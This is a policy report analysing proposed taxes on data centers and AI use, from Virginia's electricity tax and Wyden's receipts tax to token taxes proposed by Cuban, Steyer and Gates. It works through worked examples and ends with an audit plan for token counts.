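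### The first collections

The budget gave the commission 60 days to issue guidelines and scheduled the first collection for September, to cover all the tax owed since July 1. Kutner (2026), in *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million*, reports that this collection raised $25 million and that officials said they were "optimistic" about reaching $600 million for the year. In October the state collected $66.5 million, or 3% of its general fund revenue for the month. Schmidt (2026), in *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October*, puts the total for the first four months of the fiscal year at $91.4 million. The state still projects $600 million by June 30.

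At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, $25 million corresponds to about 2.3 billion kilowatt-hours over July and August, and $66.5 million corresponds to about 6 billion in September alone. Data centers did not increase their monthly consumption fivefold, so some of the summer's tax probably arrived late.

The forecast depends heavily on how much of the money arrived late. To reach $600 million, the state needs to collect an average of about $64 million a month from November through June. If October was a typical month, the state will collect about $623 million and refund a little. If the $91.4 million is the whole tax for July through September, the annual pace is only about $360 million, well below the cap. The actual total could fall between the two, and the collections for November and December should make it clearer.

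Legislators may reconsider the exemption before then. The budget required a study of the exemption, the industry's effects and other ways to raise revenue. The report is due in December 2026, in time for the 2027 legislative session.

### The Salinas bill

Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill to create a federal tax on August 13. LegiScan's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026) lists no other sponsor for the bill, H.R. 10102, and shows that it was referred to three House committees. The tax would be 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, slightly less than Virginia's tax, with no cap, refund or end date. A 100-megawatt site in Virginia would owe the federal government $8.8 million a year in addition to the state's $9.6 million.

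The U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026) is much shorter than Virginia's. It covers any facility that mainly contains equipment to "process, store, or transmit digital information" and has a capacity or peak load above one megawatt. Because it includes transmission and has no exception for internet and telephone companies, a large telephone exchange would probably owe the tax. Once a facility exceeds the threshold, the tax applies to all of its electricity, so a site just under one megawatt would owe nothing, while one running constantly at 1.1 megawatts would owe about $96,000 a year.

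The bill also imposes the tax "on each data center", which is a building, without naming who must pay. A rule like Virginia's about the utility account would help, because the owner of a building, the operator of its servers and the customers who rent them are often different companies. Salinas's office says the tax would cover power generated on site, and the text applies to all electricity used, but it has no provision for measuring on-site power. The Treasury could settle these details in regulations.

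The bill would split the revenue equally among five federal funds. Four already exist and pay for land and water conservation, affordable housing, hazardous waste cleanup, and highways. The fifth would be a new fund for federal loan guarantees for energy projects. *Rep. Salinas Introduces Bill to Tax Data Centers* (2026), from Rep. Andrea Salinas's office, estimates total revenue at $1.76 billion a year, or $352 million for each fund, which would more than double the Housing Trust Fund's current funding. Salinas says communities should not be "left footing the bill" for data centers, but the bill sets aside none of the money for the communities that host them.

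The $1.76 billion revenue estimate is probably too low. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, it corresponds to 176 billion kilowatt-hours, which Salinas's office describes as current use but which matches Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate for US data centers in 2023. The laboratory expected consumption to reach between 325 billion and 580 billion kilowatt-hours by 2028. If consumption has grown steadily toward that range, data centers are using roughly 250 billion to 360 billion kilowatt-hours in 2026, and the tax would raise $2.5 billion to $3.6 billion a year, minus a little for server rooms below the threshold.

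The range is wide partly because the federal government does not measure data centers' electricity use comprehensively. In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren and a colleague asked the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, about its plans to survey data centers. They wrote that without such data, policymakers were "operating in the dark" (Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026). A tax would supply some of this data, since anyone can divide Virginia's collections by the 1.1-cent rate to estimate how much electricity its data centers used.

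### Warren's larger tax on larger data centers

In *Why We Need to Tax AI*, a TIME op-ed published on May 27, Warren (2026) calls for a "reasonable excise tax" on the energy data centers use. The tax is part of a program that also includes a wealth tax and higher taxes on corporations. She would spend the program's revenue on universal health care, free education, a jobs guarantee and unemployment insurance. She does not give a rate or a threshold for the energy tax.

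Warren's one design principle is that "the bigger the data center, the more they pay". A flat rate already does this, since a site that uses ten times the electricity owes ten times the tax. But Warren also wants to focus on the companies that can afford to pay, which suggests a higher rate for larger users. Virginia's older electricity tax instead charges its highest rate on the first 2,500 kilowatt-hours a month, so a household pays more per kilowatt-hour than a factory.

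A rate that rises with size would need a careful definition of size. Suppose a site pays half a cent per kilowatt-hour on its first 100 megawatts of load and 1.5 cents on the rest. A single 300-megawatt data center would owe about $30.7 million a year. Three 100-megawatt sites would owe a total of $13.1 million for the same electricity, so the operator would have good reason to divide one campus into three. Congress could prevent this by basing the rate on a company's total use across the country. That would also fit Warren's aim better, because a struggling company can own a larger data center than a trillion-dollar company does.

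### How well electricity stands in for computing

The main advantage of taxing electricity is that its use is hard to hide. A company can relabel an AI service as something else, but a 100-megawatt data center needs a substation or a power plant.

However, such a tax falls on all cloud computing, including the websites, email and streaming media that JLARC, Virginia's legislative auditor, mentions in *Data Centers in Virginia*. Exempting computing other than AI would make the tax much less simple, because the state would have to know what each customer was running.

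The tax also covers the power for cooling and other equipment. Suppose one data center uses 1.1 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour that reaches its servers, and an older one uses 1.5. In Virginia the first pays 1.21 cents of tax for each kilowatt-hour of computing and the second pays 1.65 cents. The tax is therefore a poor measure of computing, but it is a useful incentive to waste less power. Donnellan calculates that saving a megawatt all year reduces the tax by about $96,000 before refunds. Cooling by evaporation often saves electricity but uses more water, which is a problem in dry places. Virginia's budget separately requires new data centers that apply for air permits in the state's eastern groundwater area after January 1, 2027, to use air cooling, recycled water or stormwater, or a closed loop.

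The flat rate is a more serious defect if the aim is to charge for damage to the climate or the grid. A data center pays the same 1.1 cents for solar power at noon as for gas power on the coldest evening of the year, when the grid may be close to its limit. The rate also doesn't vary by location. A state could fix much of this by varying the rate by hour and place, or it could leave the job to utilities. Donnellan thinks their special tariffs and capacity charges can follow the costs more closely.

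An electricity tax becomes a weaker tax on computing as chips become more efficient. The tax per unit of computing is the rate per kilowatt-hour divided by the amount of computing a kilowatt-hour can do. If a new generation of chips does twice as much computing with each kilowatt-hour, an unchanged tax rate takes half as much per unit of computing. Operators therefore have a reason to replace old servers sooner, whereas a purchase tax encourages them to wait. Revenue can still rise if operators respond to better chips by running so much more computing that total electricity use grows. But to keep the tax on each unit of computing constant, a legislature would have to keep raising the rate.

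The current rates are also very small compared with the price of AI computing. For a processor that draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and rents for $3 an hour, Virginia's tax adds 1.65 cents an hour, or about half of 1%. A tax equal to 10% of the rental price would have to be 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, two and a half times the 8-cent power price in the earlier example. It would take the largest share of revenue from computing that earns little per kilowatt-hour, such as routine work on older servers, and the smallest share from the expensive AI processors that most supporters of a compute tax want to reach.

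## Taxing data center receipts: Senator Wyden's proposal

Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed a gross receipts tax on data centers in the white paper his staff published on August 6, 2026. Under the tax, which he calls the Data Center Public Investment excise tax, operators would pay a percentage of everything their US data centers take in, with no deduction for costs. Unlike a tax on electricity, it would raise more from a new AI processor than from an old email server that draws the same power, because customers pay more to use the processor.

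The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff want a "low single-digit rate" but have not picked a number. At 3%, a processor that rents for $3 an hour would owe 9 cents an hour, more than five times what Virginia's electricity tax adds. Unlike a charge per kilowatt-hour, the tax would not shrink as chips became more efficient, but it would shrink if rental prices fell.

### Which data centers and which companies

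The staff start from a definition in federal energy law that is nearly identical to the one in the Salinas bill and likewise doesn't require a data center to run AI. They would exclude internet infrastructure, small IT departments that a business owns to serve its own workforce, and small local operators that don't sell to a hyperscaler. The exclusion for IT departments would apply only if the business doesn't sell AI, cloud computing or anything comparable. Lautz and colleagues complain that the staff define neither "internet infrastructure" nor a small local operator. That omission is forgivable in a white paper, but a statute would need both definitions.

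The tax would fall on the operator, which the staff describe as the party that runs and maintains the data center and can sell its services, whether or not it owns the building. This is clearer than the Salinas bill, which names no taxpayer, but it assumes that the same company runs the data center and sells the computing. In many buildings a landlord provides the space, power and cooling, while tenants bring their own servers and sell the computing. Walczak (2025), in *State Taxation of Data Centers*, notes that servers and network equipment make up most of a data center's capital cost. If the landlord counts as the operator, a tax on its rent would therefore miss most of the value of the computing.

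### Relief for equipment installed before 2024

Wyden's staff date the current boom from the end of 2023 and would reduce the tax for all but the largest companies if they installed equipment before then. In the staff's example, a data center has $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025. The old assets are 20% of the total, so the operator's tax falls by 20%.

The calculation uses the assets' original cost, before depreciation. A server from 2021 counts at its full price even if it is nearly worthless, so an operator has a reason to keep it in the building.

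An operator could also reduce its tax by putting old and new equipment in the same data center. Suppose it has $200 million of old equipment that earns $20 million a year, and $800 million of new equipment that earns $380 million. If they are in separate data centers, the old equipment's receipts are exempt and the operator pays tax on $380 million. If they are in the same data center, 20% of the combined $400 million is exempt and the operator pays tax on $320 million. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) warned Wyden that companies might expand existing sites to avoid the tax, and this is one way they could do it. Congress could prevent this by requiring operators to report receipts from old and new equipment separately, if operators can tell which equipment earned which receipts.

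### Computing that nobody sells

The hardest problem for a receipts tax is a company that uses its own data center. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers sells subscriptions to the public but doesn't sell itself the computing, so the data center has no receipts. Walczak describes a similar gap in state corporate taxes, where a hyperscaler's own data center does not count as serving outside customers.

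An ordinary receipts tax would therefore collect from companies that rent computing and miss some of the largest companies that own it. It would also encourage more companies to build their own data centers. Wyden's staff list other arrangements that could hide receipts. An operator could sell cheaply to a company in which it holds a large stake. A hyperscaler could agree before construction starts to lease all of a data center's servers for many years, and so control the site without owning it.

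To make up for the missing receipts, the staff propose that the government calculate a deemed minimum for the largest companies, an amount that it would treat a data center as having taken in. The minimum would include part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, the year's expenses, such as rent, wages and electricity, and a profit markup based on returns in the technology industry. The operator would pay tax on its actual receipts or the deemed minimum, whichever was greater. The staff compare the method to cost-plus transfer pricing, in which a multinational company prices a sale between two of its subsidiaries by adding a markup to the seller's costs.

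The staff suggest two thresholds. The minimum would cover every data center that a company owns, leases or operates if the company's data center assets originally cost more than $25 billion. It would also cover any data center that provides more than half its services to a customer who spends at least $2 billion a year on data center services.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A data center has $4 billion of servers and a $1 billion building, including its power and cooling systems. Electricity, wages and other yearly expenses come to $150 million. The government adds one-fifth of the servers' cost ($800 million) and one-twentieth of the building's ($50 million) each year, which brings the yearly cost to $1 billion. With a markup of 10%, the deemed minimum is $1.1 billion. The tax rate is 3%.

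In the first column, a hyperscaler owns the data center and uses all of it for its own AI service. In the other two, an independent operator owns the same data center and leases all of it to the hyperscaler at a high or low rent. The hyperscaler is above the $25 billion threshold, so the minimum applies in every case.

| $ million a year | Hyperscaler uses its own data center | Independent operator, high rent | Independent operator, low rent |
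|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual receipts | 0 | 1,250 | 1,050 |
| Deemed minimum | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Tax with no minimum | 0 | 37.5 | 31.5 |
| Tax with the minimum | 33.0 | 37.5 | 33.0 |
| Tax as a share of the operator's profit | Not applicable | 15% | 66% |

Without the minimum, the hyperscaler would save $37.5 million a year in tax by owning the data center instead of leasing it at the high rent. The minimum cuts that saving to $4.5 million. Some saving remains because the independent operator charges 25% more than its costs, while the government assumes a markup of 10%.

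A markup of 25% would remove the advantage. At 40%, however, the deemed minimum would be $1.4 billion, and the independent operator would owe tax on at least $150 million that it never received. Congress could easily set the markup too high if it used a figure for the technology industry as a whole, because a data center landlord may earn much less than a software company.

The assumed life of the servers matters even more. AI servers may last only three years, while Walczak gives five to six years for servers used in traditional cloud computing. If the government spread the cost of the servers over three years, the hyperscaler in the example would owe $50.6 million a year instead of $33 million. If it spread the cost over six years, the company would owe $28.6 million a year. Companies would presumably argue for a long life when calculating this tax and a short one when deducting the cost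 of the same servers from their income.

For the largest companies, which use their own data centers, the proposal would work much like a stock tax, although it looks like a flow tax. In the example, equipment and buildings account for 85% of the cost on which the government calculates the minimum, so the hyperscaler would owe most of the tax even if its servers sat idle. The tax on each server would come to 3.3% of its price, spread over five years. Wyden would also withdraw bonus depreciation from new data centers, which would be equivalent to a 3.3% tax on equipment. The tax on each server would be worth slightly less than that because it is spread over time.

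### Ways around the minimum

The $25 billion threshold creates a large jump in tax. A company that runs its own AI service in data centers with the same proportions as the one in the example would owe about $172 million a year on this internal use if it had $26 billion of assets. With $24 billion it would owe nothing on this use, unless it also bought $2 billion of data center services a year from others. Below the threshold, a company could still save tax by building its own data centers instead of renting. Congress could soften the jump by applying the minimum only to assets above $25 billion.

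A second weakness is that the proposal compares a data center's total receipts with its total minimum. Suppose the hyperscaler rents out 80% of its computing for $1.2 billion and uses the remaining 20% itself. Its actual receipts exceed the $1.1 billion minimum, so it pays $36 million, and its own use adds nothing to the tax. If the government instead calculated a minimum for the 20% alone and added it to the actual receipts, the company would pay $42.6 million. This would be a better rule, although the company would have to record how much computing it used itself.

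The test can also make a company pay tax on more than it receives. If the independent operator took in $1 billion one year and $1.2 billion the next, it would pay tax on $2.3 billion, $100 million more than it received over the two years. Wyden's staff may offer a limited credit to companies in this position.

Lautz and colleagues object that the minimum could catch anyone with a complex financial arrangement involving a data center. The staff's wording is narrower: it covers the largest companies when their loans, guarantees or other arrangements amount to control of a data center. But lawyers could dispute what amounts to control. For example, a hyperscaler's long lease may be the only reason a bank was willing to finance the building.

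### How 3% of receipts can become all of the profit

A company pays a receipts tax out of its profit, so the share of profit taken can be much higher than the tax rate. That share is the tax rate divided by the profit margin, which is profit as a percentage of receipts. The table leaves out all other taxes and assumes that the operator doesn't raise its prices.

| Profit margin before tax | Share of profit taken by a 1% tax | By a 3% tax | By a 4% tax |
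|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 150% | 200% |
| 5% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| 15% | 7% | 20% | 27% |
| 30% | 3% | 10% | 13% |

Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, applies this arithmetic to Walczak's $1 billion model data center, which makes a yearly profit of $33 million on $220 million in revenue, a 15% margin. A 3% tax would cost it $6.6 million, or 20% of its profit. According to Michel, federal, state and local taxes already take between 24% of profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, and 80% in Santa Clara County, California. The new tax would raise the total to 44% in Charlotte and exactly 100% in Santa Clara County.

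Michel gets a total above 100% of profit, in four of Walczak's 12 locations, by lowering the margin to 10%. At that margin, Wyden's tax alone takes 30% of profit. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on local taxes. In Santa Clara, existing taxes come to about $26 million, mostly property and electricity taxes that don't fall when profits do. A 10% margin leaves a profit of only $22 million, so the existing taxes would take all or nearly all of it before Wyden's tax collected anything.

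Michel also adds the full $6.6 million to each data center's tax bill. But businesses can normally deduct an excise tax from their taxable income, which would save about $1.4 million at the 21% federal rate. With a 15% margin, the deduction would lower the Santa Clara total to about 96%.

Michel's starting rates may be too low. The Platte Institute's *Nebraska's Tax Code Lets It Compete for Data Center Investment*, which draws on the same Tax Foundation work, reports that state and local taxes alone take 24% of profit in Papillion, Nebraska, and less in Charlotte. Michel puts the total for Charlotte at 24%, which would be right only if state and local taxes there took about 4%. If his rates leave out federal income tax, the true totals are higher, and Santa Clara's would reach about 100% even after the deduction.

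His calculation also holds prices constant. An operator that raised its prices by 3.1% would recover the whole tax, and it could probably raise them by part of that amount if its competitors owed the tax too. This would be harder if its customers had signed long fixed-price leases, or could switch to a data center abroad or one with mostly pre-2024 equipment. Michel's result therefore holds for an operator that has a thin margin, pays very high local taxes and cannot raise its prices. Some operators may fit that description, particularly in the first years of the tax, but they are not a good basis for his warning that the tax could end new data center development, partly because a company could build where local taxes are lower, such as in Charlotte.

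At a 1% rate, the tax would take less than 7% of the model data center's profit, and Santa Clara's total would be below 87%.

Michel is more convincing about who would suffer most. Operators with thin margins would lose the largest share of their profit, even though hyperscalers would pay most of the money and Wyden's staff expect the tax to fall mainly on the companies most able to pay. A 3% tax would take 60% of an operator's profit if its margin were 5%, but 10% if its margin were 30%. The deemed minimum can raise that share, as in the example, where the independent operator with the low rent pays 66% of its profit. Congress could exempt the first few hundred million dollars of each company's receipts, which would help small operators but not large ones with thin margins. A cap based on profit would help both, but the government would have to measure each data center's profit, and companies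 could reduce the tax by shifting profit elsewhere.

A tax meant to charge for harm could reasonably ignore profit, because a data center that loses money can strain the grid and disturb its neighbors as much as a profitable one. But receipts are a poor measure of that harm. If rental prices double, the operator's tax doubles while the noise and electricity use stay the same. Wyden's tax is easier to defend as a way to raise money from the boom than as compensation for local damage.

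### Public Citizen and the property industry

Public Citizen supports the tax and suggests adding an excise tax on data centers' energy use, which would track some of the local burdens better than receipts do. An operator could get a lower rate if it reduced households' electricity prices by at least 1%. The lower rate would be hard to apply because utilities and their regulators set those prices.

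Public Citizen's suggestions on enforcement are more practical. It proposes that small local data centers register with the Internal Revenue Service, to make it harder for hyperscalers to use them to avoid the tax. It would also define a relevant data center as one of at least 20 megawatts, far above the one-megawatt thresholds in Virginia and the Salinas bill. A threshold in megawatts would be easier to check than a word like "small", although a company could respond by building several 19-megawatt sites. Public Citizen also asks Wyden to consider taxing private equity firms and other investors that own data centers without operating them.

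The Real Estate Roundtable, a trade group for property owners and investors, objects to singling out data centers. Its newsletter, Roundtable Weekly, calls the changes "discriminatory tax penalties" that would deny data centers the benefit of general rules for capital investment. This is the neutrality argument again, applied to the half of the plan that withdraws existing tax breaks rather than to the receipts tax.

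### The October draft and the use of the money

In August, Wyden had not decided how to spend the revenue. His staff asked for comments and said he thought directly helping people harmed by AI's economic effects should be a priority. Gordon and Patel responded that the debate had turned to "which tax?" before lawmakers had decided what a tax should achieve.

Wyden released draft legislation on October 23, as the staff had promised. The Senate Finance Committee's announcement, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026), still describes an excise tax on data center operators but gives no rate or revenue estimate. The draft also adds research and development tax credits to the breaks data centers would lose. Public Citizen had named those credits in its August comments as a benefit Congress might revoke.

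Wyden now presents the tax more specifically as a way to fund help for workers. He released it alongside a draft of the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, backed by Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren. That bill would set minimum standards for unemployment benefits and extend the benefits for longer during downturns. It would also create an allowance for jobseekers, including gig workers, and a program called Transition Wages to support people displaced by AI while they retrain.

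A receipts tax suits this kind of spending better than a profits tax because unemployment benefits cost the most in a recession, when profits tend to fall much faster than sales. The deemed minimum would make the revenue steadier still, since a hyperscaler would keep owing tax on the cost of its servers even if its customers left. But it would also hurt an operator that was already losing money, which might then lay off some of its own workers.

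## A flat charge per token: Mark Cuban's proposal

In mid-May 2026 the billionaire investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal tax on commercial AI providers of less than 50 cents per million tokens. He likened it to a sales tax, but it is a per-unit tax. A provider would owe the same amount on a million tokens whether it sold them for $15, sold them for 30 cents or gave them away. One advantage over Wyden's receipts tax is that it would cover a search engine's free AI answers, which generate no receipts but still require processing tokens.

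Cuban expected providers to respond by becoming more efficient, which would save them more than they paid in tax, according to BeInCrypto's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*. Their data centers would then put less strain on the power grid. He expected the tax to raise about $10 billion a year at first, which the government could use to pay down its debt or help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. He thought the tax could grow by 30 to 100 times over a decade, according to *Billionaire Mark Cuban Says Crypto's Biggest Players Now Want More Regulation* (Basu, 2026).

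The starting figure is plausible. The newsletter ranbeer puts the market at about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month in late 2025. At the full 50 cents per million tokens, the tax would raise $9 billion a year on that volume. Some of those tokens presumably came from exempt models or went to customers abroad, but use has been growing quickly.

The efficiency claim is weaker. Digital Today lists the improvements Cuban had in mind: better tokenization, caching (storing work to avoid repeating it), routing requests to suitable models, and choosing better locations for computing. Routing an easy question to a small model can save a lot of electricity, but the tax stays the same if the small model uses as many tokens. Moving the work to a region with spare power doesn't change the tax either. Better tokenization would lower the tax, but it might save little power. An electricity tax like Virginia's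 rewards most of these savings more directly. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defense company Anduril, replied to Cuban that providers already have enough financial reason to be efficient.

### What counts as a token

The FinOps Foundation gives the usual rule of thumb that 1,500 English words make about 2,048 tokens, so a million tokens is roughly 730,000 words. But each family of models has its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and a token can also be a piece of an image, a sound or a video.

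One of David Friedman's main objections, in his Substack post "Taxing AI Tokens is a Bad Idea", is that the number of tokens in a text depends on its language. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026), he points out that Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as English, and that some less common languages take 10 to 15 times as many. A provider that owed 50 cents on an English text would owe $1 to $1.50 on the same text in Mandarin and $5 to $7.50 in one of those other languages.

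Providers also choose their own tokenizers. A company that designed one with longer tokens, and so needed 20% fewer of them, would pay 20% less tax on the same text. It couldn't switch tokenizers immediately, because a model has to learn from text split the same way as the text it will later read. But AI companies train new models often, and the tax would give them a reason to change the tokenizer each time.

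The tax would also have to specify which tokens count. Many models generate long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the user sees only a summary of it or nothing. If a model generates 6,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and then a 300-token answer, counting the reasoning makes the tax on its output 21 times as high.

Conversations raise a similar problem, because a model usually processes the whole conversation so far before each reply. Ten exchanges of 1,000 tokens each make a conversation of 10,000 tokens, but the model processes 55,000 in total. At 50 cents per million, the tax would be half a cent on 10,000 tokens and 2.75 cents on 55,000. Providers often use caching to avoid most of the repeated work, so a tax on all 55,000 tokens would mostly charge for computing that wasn't done.

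Congress could settle these questions by defining how tokens are counted, for example by requiring every provider to use one standard tokenizer. It would still need a way to audit the counts, particularly for tokens that customers never see.

### Tokens and economic value

Friedman also objects that tokens are a poor measure of economic value. A million tokens might produce spam or expert legal analysis, and people use many tokens for things other than work.

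Suppose one provider charges $15 per million tokens for its best model and another charges 30 cents for a simple one. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would add about 3% to the first price and 167% to the second. Sorting email with the cheap model would become much more expensive, while a law firm that used the best model in place of a junior lawyer would see little change in its costs. That is an odd result for a tax whose revenue might go to displaced workers. A percentage tax, such as the 10% surcharge that Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo suggested in April, would raise both prices by the same proportion.

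A tax can be reasonable even if it tracks value poorly. A gasoline tax, for example, ignores the value of the trip but can still be a reasonable charge for wear on the roads. But token counts don't track physical resource use well either. A large model generally uses far more computing and electricity per token than a small one, and the provider would owe the same tax per token on both.

Cuban answered his critics with a comparison to cryptocurrency. Benzinga's *Mark Cuban Said He Was 'Crucified' For Backing Crypto Regulation* quotes him as saying that "EVERYONE" in crypto had also thought any regulation was bad. The largest crypto companies now lobby for clear rules. He may be right that AI companies will come to accept regulation, but that does not answer Friedman, whose objection is to the unit of the tax and would apply even if the AI industry supported it.

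### A fixed tax on a falling price

Friedman says token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years running. He argues that a fixed tax would become confiscatory, and that a tax that fell with prices would lose its revenue. Other estimates of the decline are much lower. The venture capital firm a16z, cited in the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha, puts it at about tenfold a year for a model of a given ability.

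Even at the lower estimate, the tax would soon exceed the price. The table starts with a service that costs $15 per million tokens, on the assumption that the price for the same quality falls tenfold each year.

| Years after the tax begins | Price before tax, per million tokens | 50-cent tax as a share of the price | Tax that would stay at 3.3% of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $15.00 | 3.3% | 50 cents |
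| 1 | $1.50 | 33% | 5 cents |
| 2 | 15 cents | 333% | 0.5 cents |
| 3 | 1.5 cents | 3,333% | 0.05 cents |

If the price fell at Friedman's rate, it would reach 7.5 cents after one year, and the tax would be nearly seven times the price.

A fixed tax also limits how far customers' prices can fall. Over the first two years in the table, the price before tax falls 100-fold. If providers pass on the whole tax, the customer's price falls from $15.50 to 65 cents, only about 24-fold. After that, it can hardly fall further, however cheap computing becomes.

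These figures apply to a customer who keeps buying the same quality. Many customers will instead move to each new model, and the best models can stay expensive. The AI Daily Brief says that token prices were rising in May and that companies were limiting their experiments with AI as a result. The price of last year's abilities can fall even while customers spend more on this year's. For a customer who always pays $15, the tax stays at about 3%. The burden would then grow mainly on older and simpler uses of AI, where prices fall furthest.

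Congress could lower the rate every year. Whether revenue would then collapse, as Friedman expects, depends on how much token use grows. If the rate falls tenfold, revenue halves if token use grows fivefold and doubles if it grows twentyfold.

Cuban's long-run forecast has a related problem. If the tax rate stayed constant, a 30-fold increase in token use would bring in $300 billion a year, on about 600 quadrillion tokens. Even if the average price started at $15 per million tokens and only halved each year, a much slower decline than in either estimate, those tokens would cost about $9 billion before tax after ten years. A $300 billion tax on $9 billion of sales is unrealistic because customers would use far fewer tokens or get them from an exempt source. The forecast could come true only if average prices stayed fairly high.

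### Where the exemptions would send users

To limit the burden on innovation, Cuban would exempt open-weight models and models that people run on their own devices. It is unclear how the exemption would apply to a cloud company that sells access to an open-weight model.

If those sales were exempt, customers could avoid the tax by choosing a different model. A closed model priced at 30 cents would cost 80 cents with the tax, so a cloud company could charge 75 cents for an open-weight model of the same quality and still undercut it. A developer might also publish the weights of its cheaper models to sell access to them tax-free. The exemption would shrink the tax base most among cheap models, where the tax is largest relative to price.

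Exempting only self-hosted models would benefit large companies most. Suppose a company uses 2 trillion tokens a year at 30 cents per million. It pays the provider $600,000, plus $1 million to cover the tax. If it could run an open-weight model on its own servers for $1.2 million, twice the provider's price, it would save $400,000 by switching. But the computing itself would cost $600,000 more, and the government would collect nothing. The company's servers might also sit idle more often than a large provider's, which would waste some of the electricity Cuban wants to save.

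The AI Daily Brief expects large firms to respond to the tax by running their own servers or negotiating discounts, while everyone else pays more to experiment. Small businesses usually can't afford their own servers. This disadvantage matters less when tokens are priced at $15 per million, because the tax would then add only 3%, and few companies would move their computing to avoid it.

Friedman and Luckey both warn that customers would also turn to foreign providers. That depends on whether the law covers foreign companies' sales to Americans and whether the government can collect the tax from them. The incentive to switch would again be strongest for customers of the cheapest services. Luckey also predicts that the government would build a system to track all use of AI. To levy the tax, the government would need only each provider's token total, although checking that total could require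 more detailed records.

### Tom Steyer's plan for California

Tom Steyer, a billionaire environmental activist and former hedge fund manager, proposed a tax on AI use before Cuban did. *Tom Steyer’s tech and AI plan* (DiFeliciantonio and Katzenberger, 2026) dates his first AI plan as a candidate for governor to March 4. The plan would have taxed businesses for using AI and put money into a state investment fund. At a town hall on March 31, he hinted that some heads of large AI companies thought the idea was fair. Gizmodo's *This California Billionaire Wants to Tax AI Tokens* traces the idea to Amodei of Anthropic and reports that Steyer said the details would have to be negotiated.

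In May, Steyer promised in *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era* (2026) to ask voters to approve a token tax. The revenue would go into a Golden State Sovereign Wealth Fund to pay for infrastructure, clean energy, housing and public services. Part of the revenue would fund jobs for people affected by AI, in work such as modernizing the electrical grid and reducing wildfire risk.

Steyer did not specify what fraction of a cent he would charge per unit of data. If the unit is a token, even a thousandth of a cent comes to $10 per million tokens, 20 times Cuban's maximum of 50 cents. A charge equal to Cuban's maximum would be one twenty-thousandth of a cent per token. Mallory McMorrow, then running for the Senate in Michigan, also proposed a fraction of a cent per token and called it a "modest fee". A fraction of a cent per token could mean anything from a negligible tax to one that would end most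 commercial use of AI.

Steyer's plan lost its candidate when he failed to reach the November ballot, as Washington (2026) reports in *In California, a Former Biden Official Will Face Fox News Personality*. Xavier Becerra won the governorship on November 3, according to Kuang (2026) in *It’s official*. During the primary, Steyer's campaign complained in *Tom Steyer Unveils “A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era” Plan* that Becerra had no plan to tax AI companies. This was a rival's description, but it gives little reason to expect Becerra to adopt the tax. Supporters could try to pass it without him, because California lets citizens put measures on the ballot by petition.

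### Bill Gates's call for a token tax

In August Bill Gates updated his 2017 proposal for a robot tax, recommending that governments tax both AI tokens and robots. He argued that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*). He would also protect some work from AI altogether, such as childcare and jury service (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens*). Fortune (2026) discusses his proposal alongside Representative Greg Casar's bill, which would tax tokens by a different formula.

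To remove the nudge Gates describes, a token tax would have to be comparable to the taxes on a worker. An American employee earning $50,000 a year and their employer together owe $7,650 in payroll taxes. If an AI system did the same job with a billion tokens a year, Cuban's tax would be at most $500. A tax of a thousandth of a cent per token would be $10,000.

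## Measuring and auditing use: tokens against computing operations

A token tax relies on token counts reported by the companies that owe it. The fullest plan for checking those counts comes from Irwin and colleagues in Oxford's engineering department, who published it in March 2026 and revised it in June. Their tax would be a percentage of what an AI provider bills for tokens. Providers with little revenue would be exempt, and so would sales to other businesses. The checks are meant to catch a provider that bills its customers for too many tokens and reports too few to the government.

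### The audit plan

Cloud companies would do most of the checking. Many AI providers run their models on rented servers, and the cloud company that owns the servers can keep its own record of what they do. Under this plan, the cloud company would log the tokens, calculate the tax and report it to the government.

An audit would begin by comparing the number of tokens a provider reports with its own logs, without looking inside the model. Cloud companies already record how much computing a customer uses and whether the customer is training a model or running one. They would also have to start recording tokens and find a way to do it that keeps users' conversations private.

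If the logs were inconclusive, the provider would pay a standard rate based on the average number of tokens per request for its type of model. The idea comes from Norway's oil taxes, which use an official price instead of the one a company reports. If the average were 2,000 tokens and the provider reported 800 for each of a million requests, it would owe tax on 2 billion tokens instead of 800 million. An independent commission would keep the averages up to date, with separate rates for different languages.

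Standard rates would stop only crude cheating, because they would apply only when a report fell below some threshold, say 1,600 tokens per request. A provider whose true average was 4,000 could report 1,700 and pay less than half of what it owed. Averages are also a poor guide to actual use, since a simple question takes a few hundred tokens and a long programming task takes millions.

As a last resort, the provider would have to show outside auditors how its model generated the output, including any hidden reasoning. Irwin and colleagues would rather avoid these inspections because companies guard their models as trade secrets. But they concede that the log checks and the standard rates are unsolved problems, so a tax that started now would need inspections from the beginning.

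The plan is weakest when the cloud company and the AI provider are the same business, as at Google. Irwin and colleagues would give the combined company the same duties, so it would audit itself.

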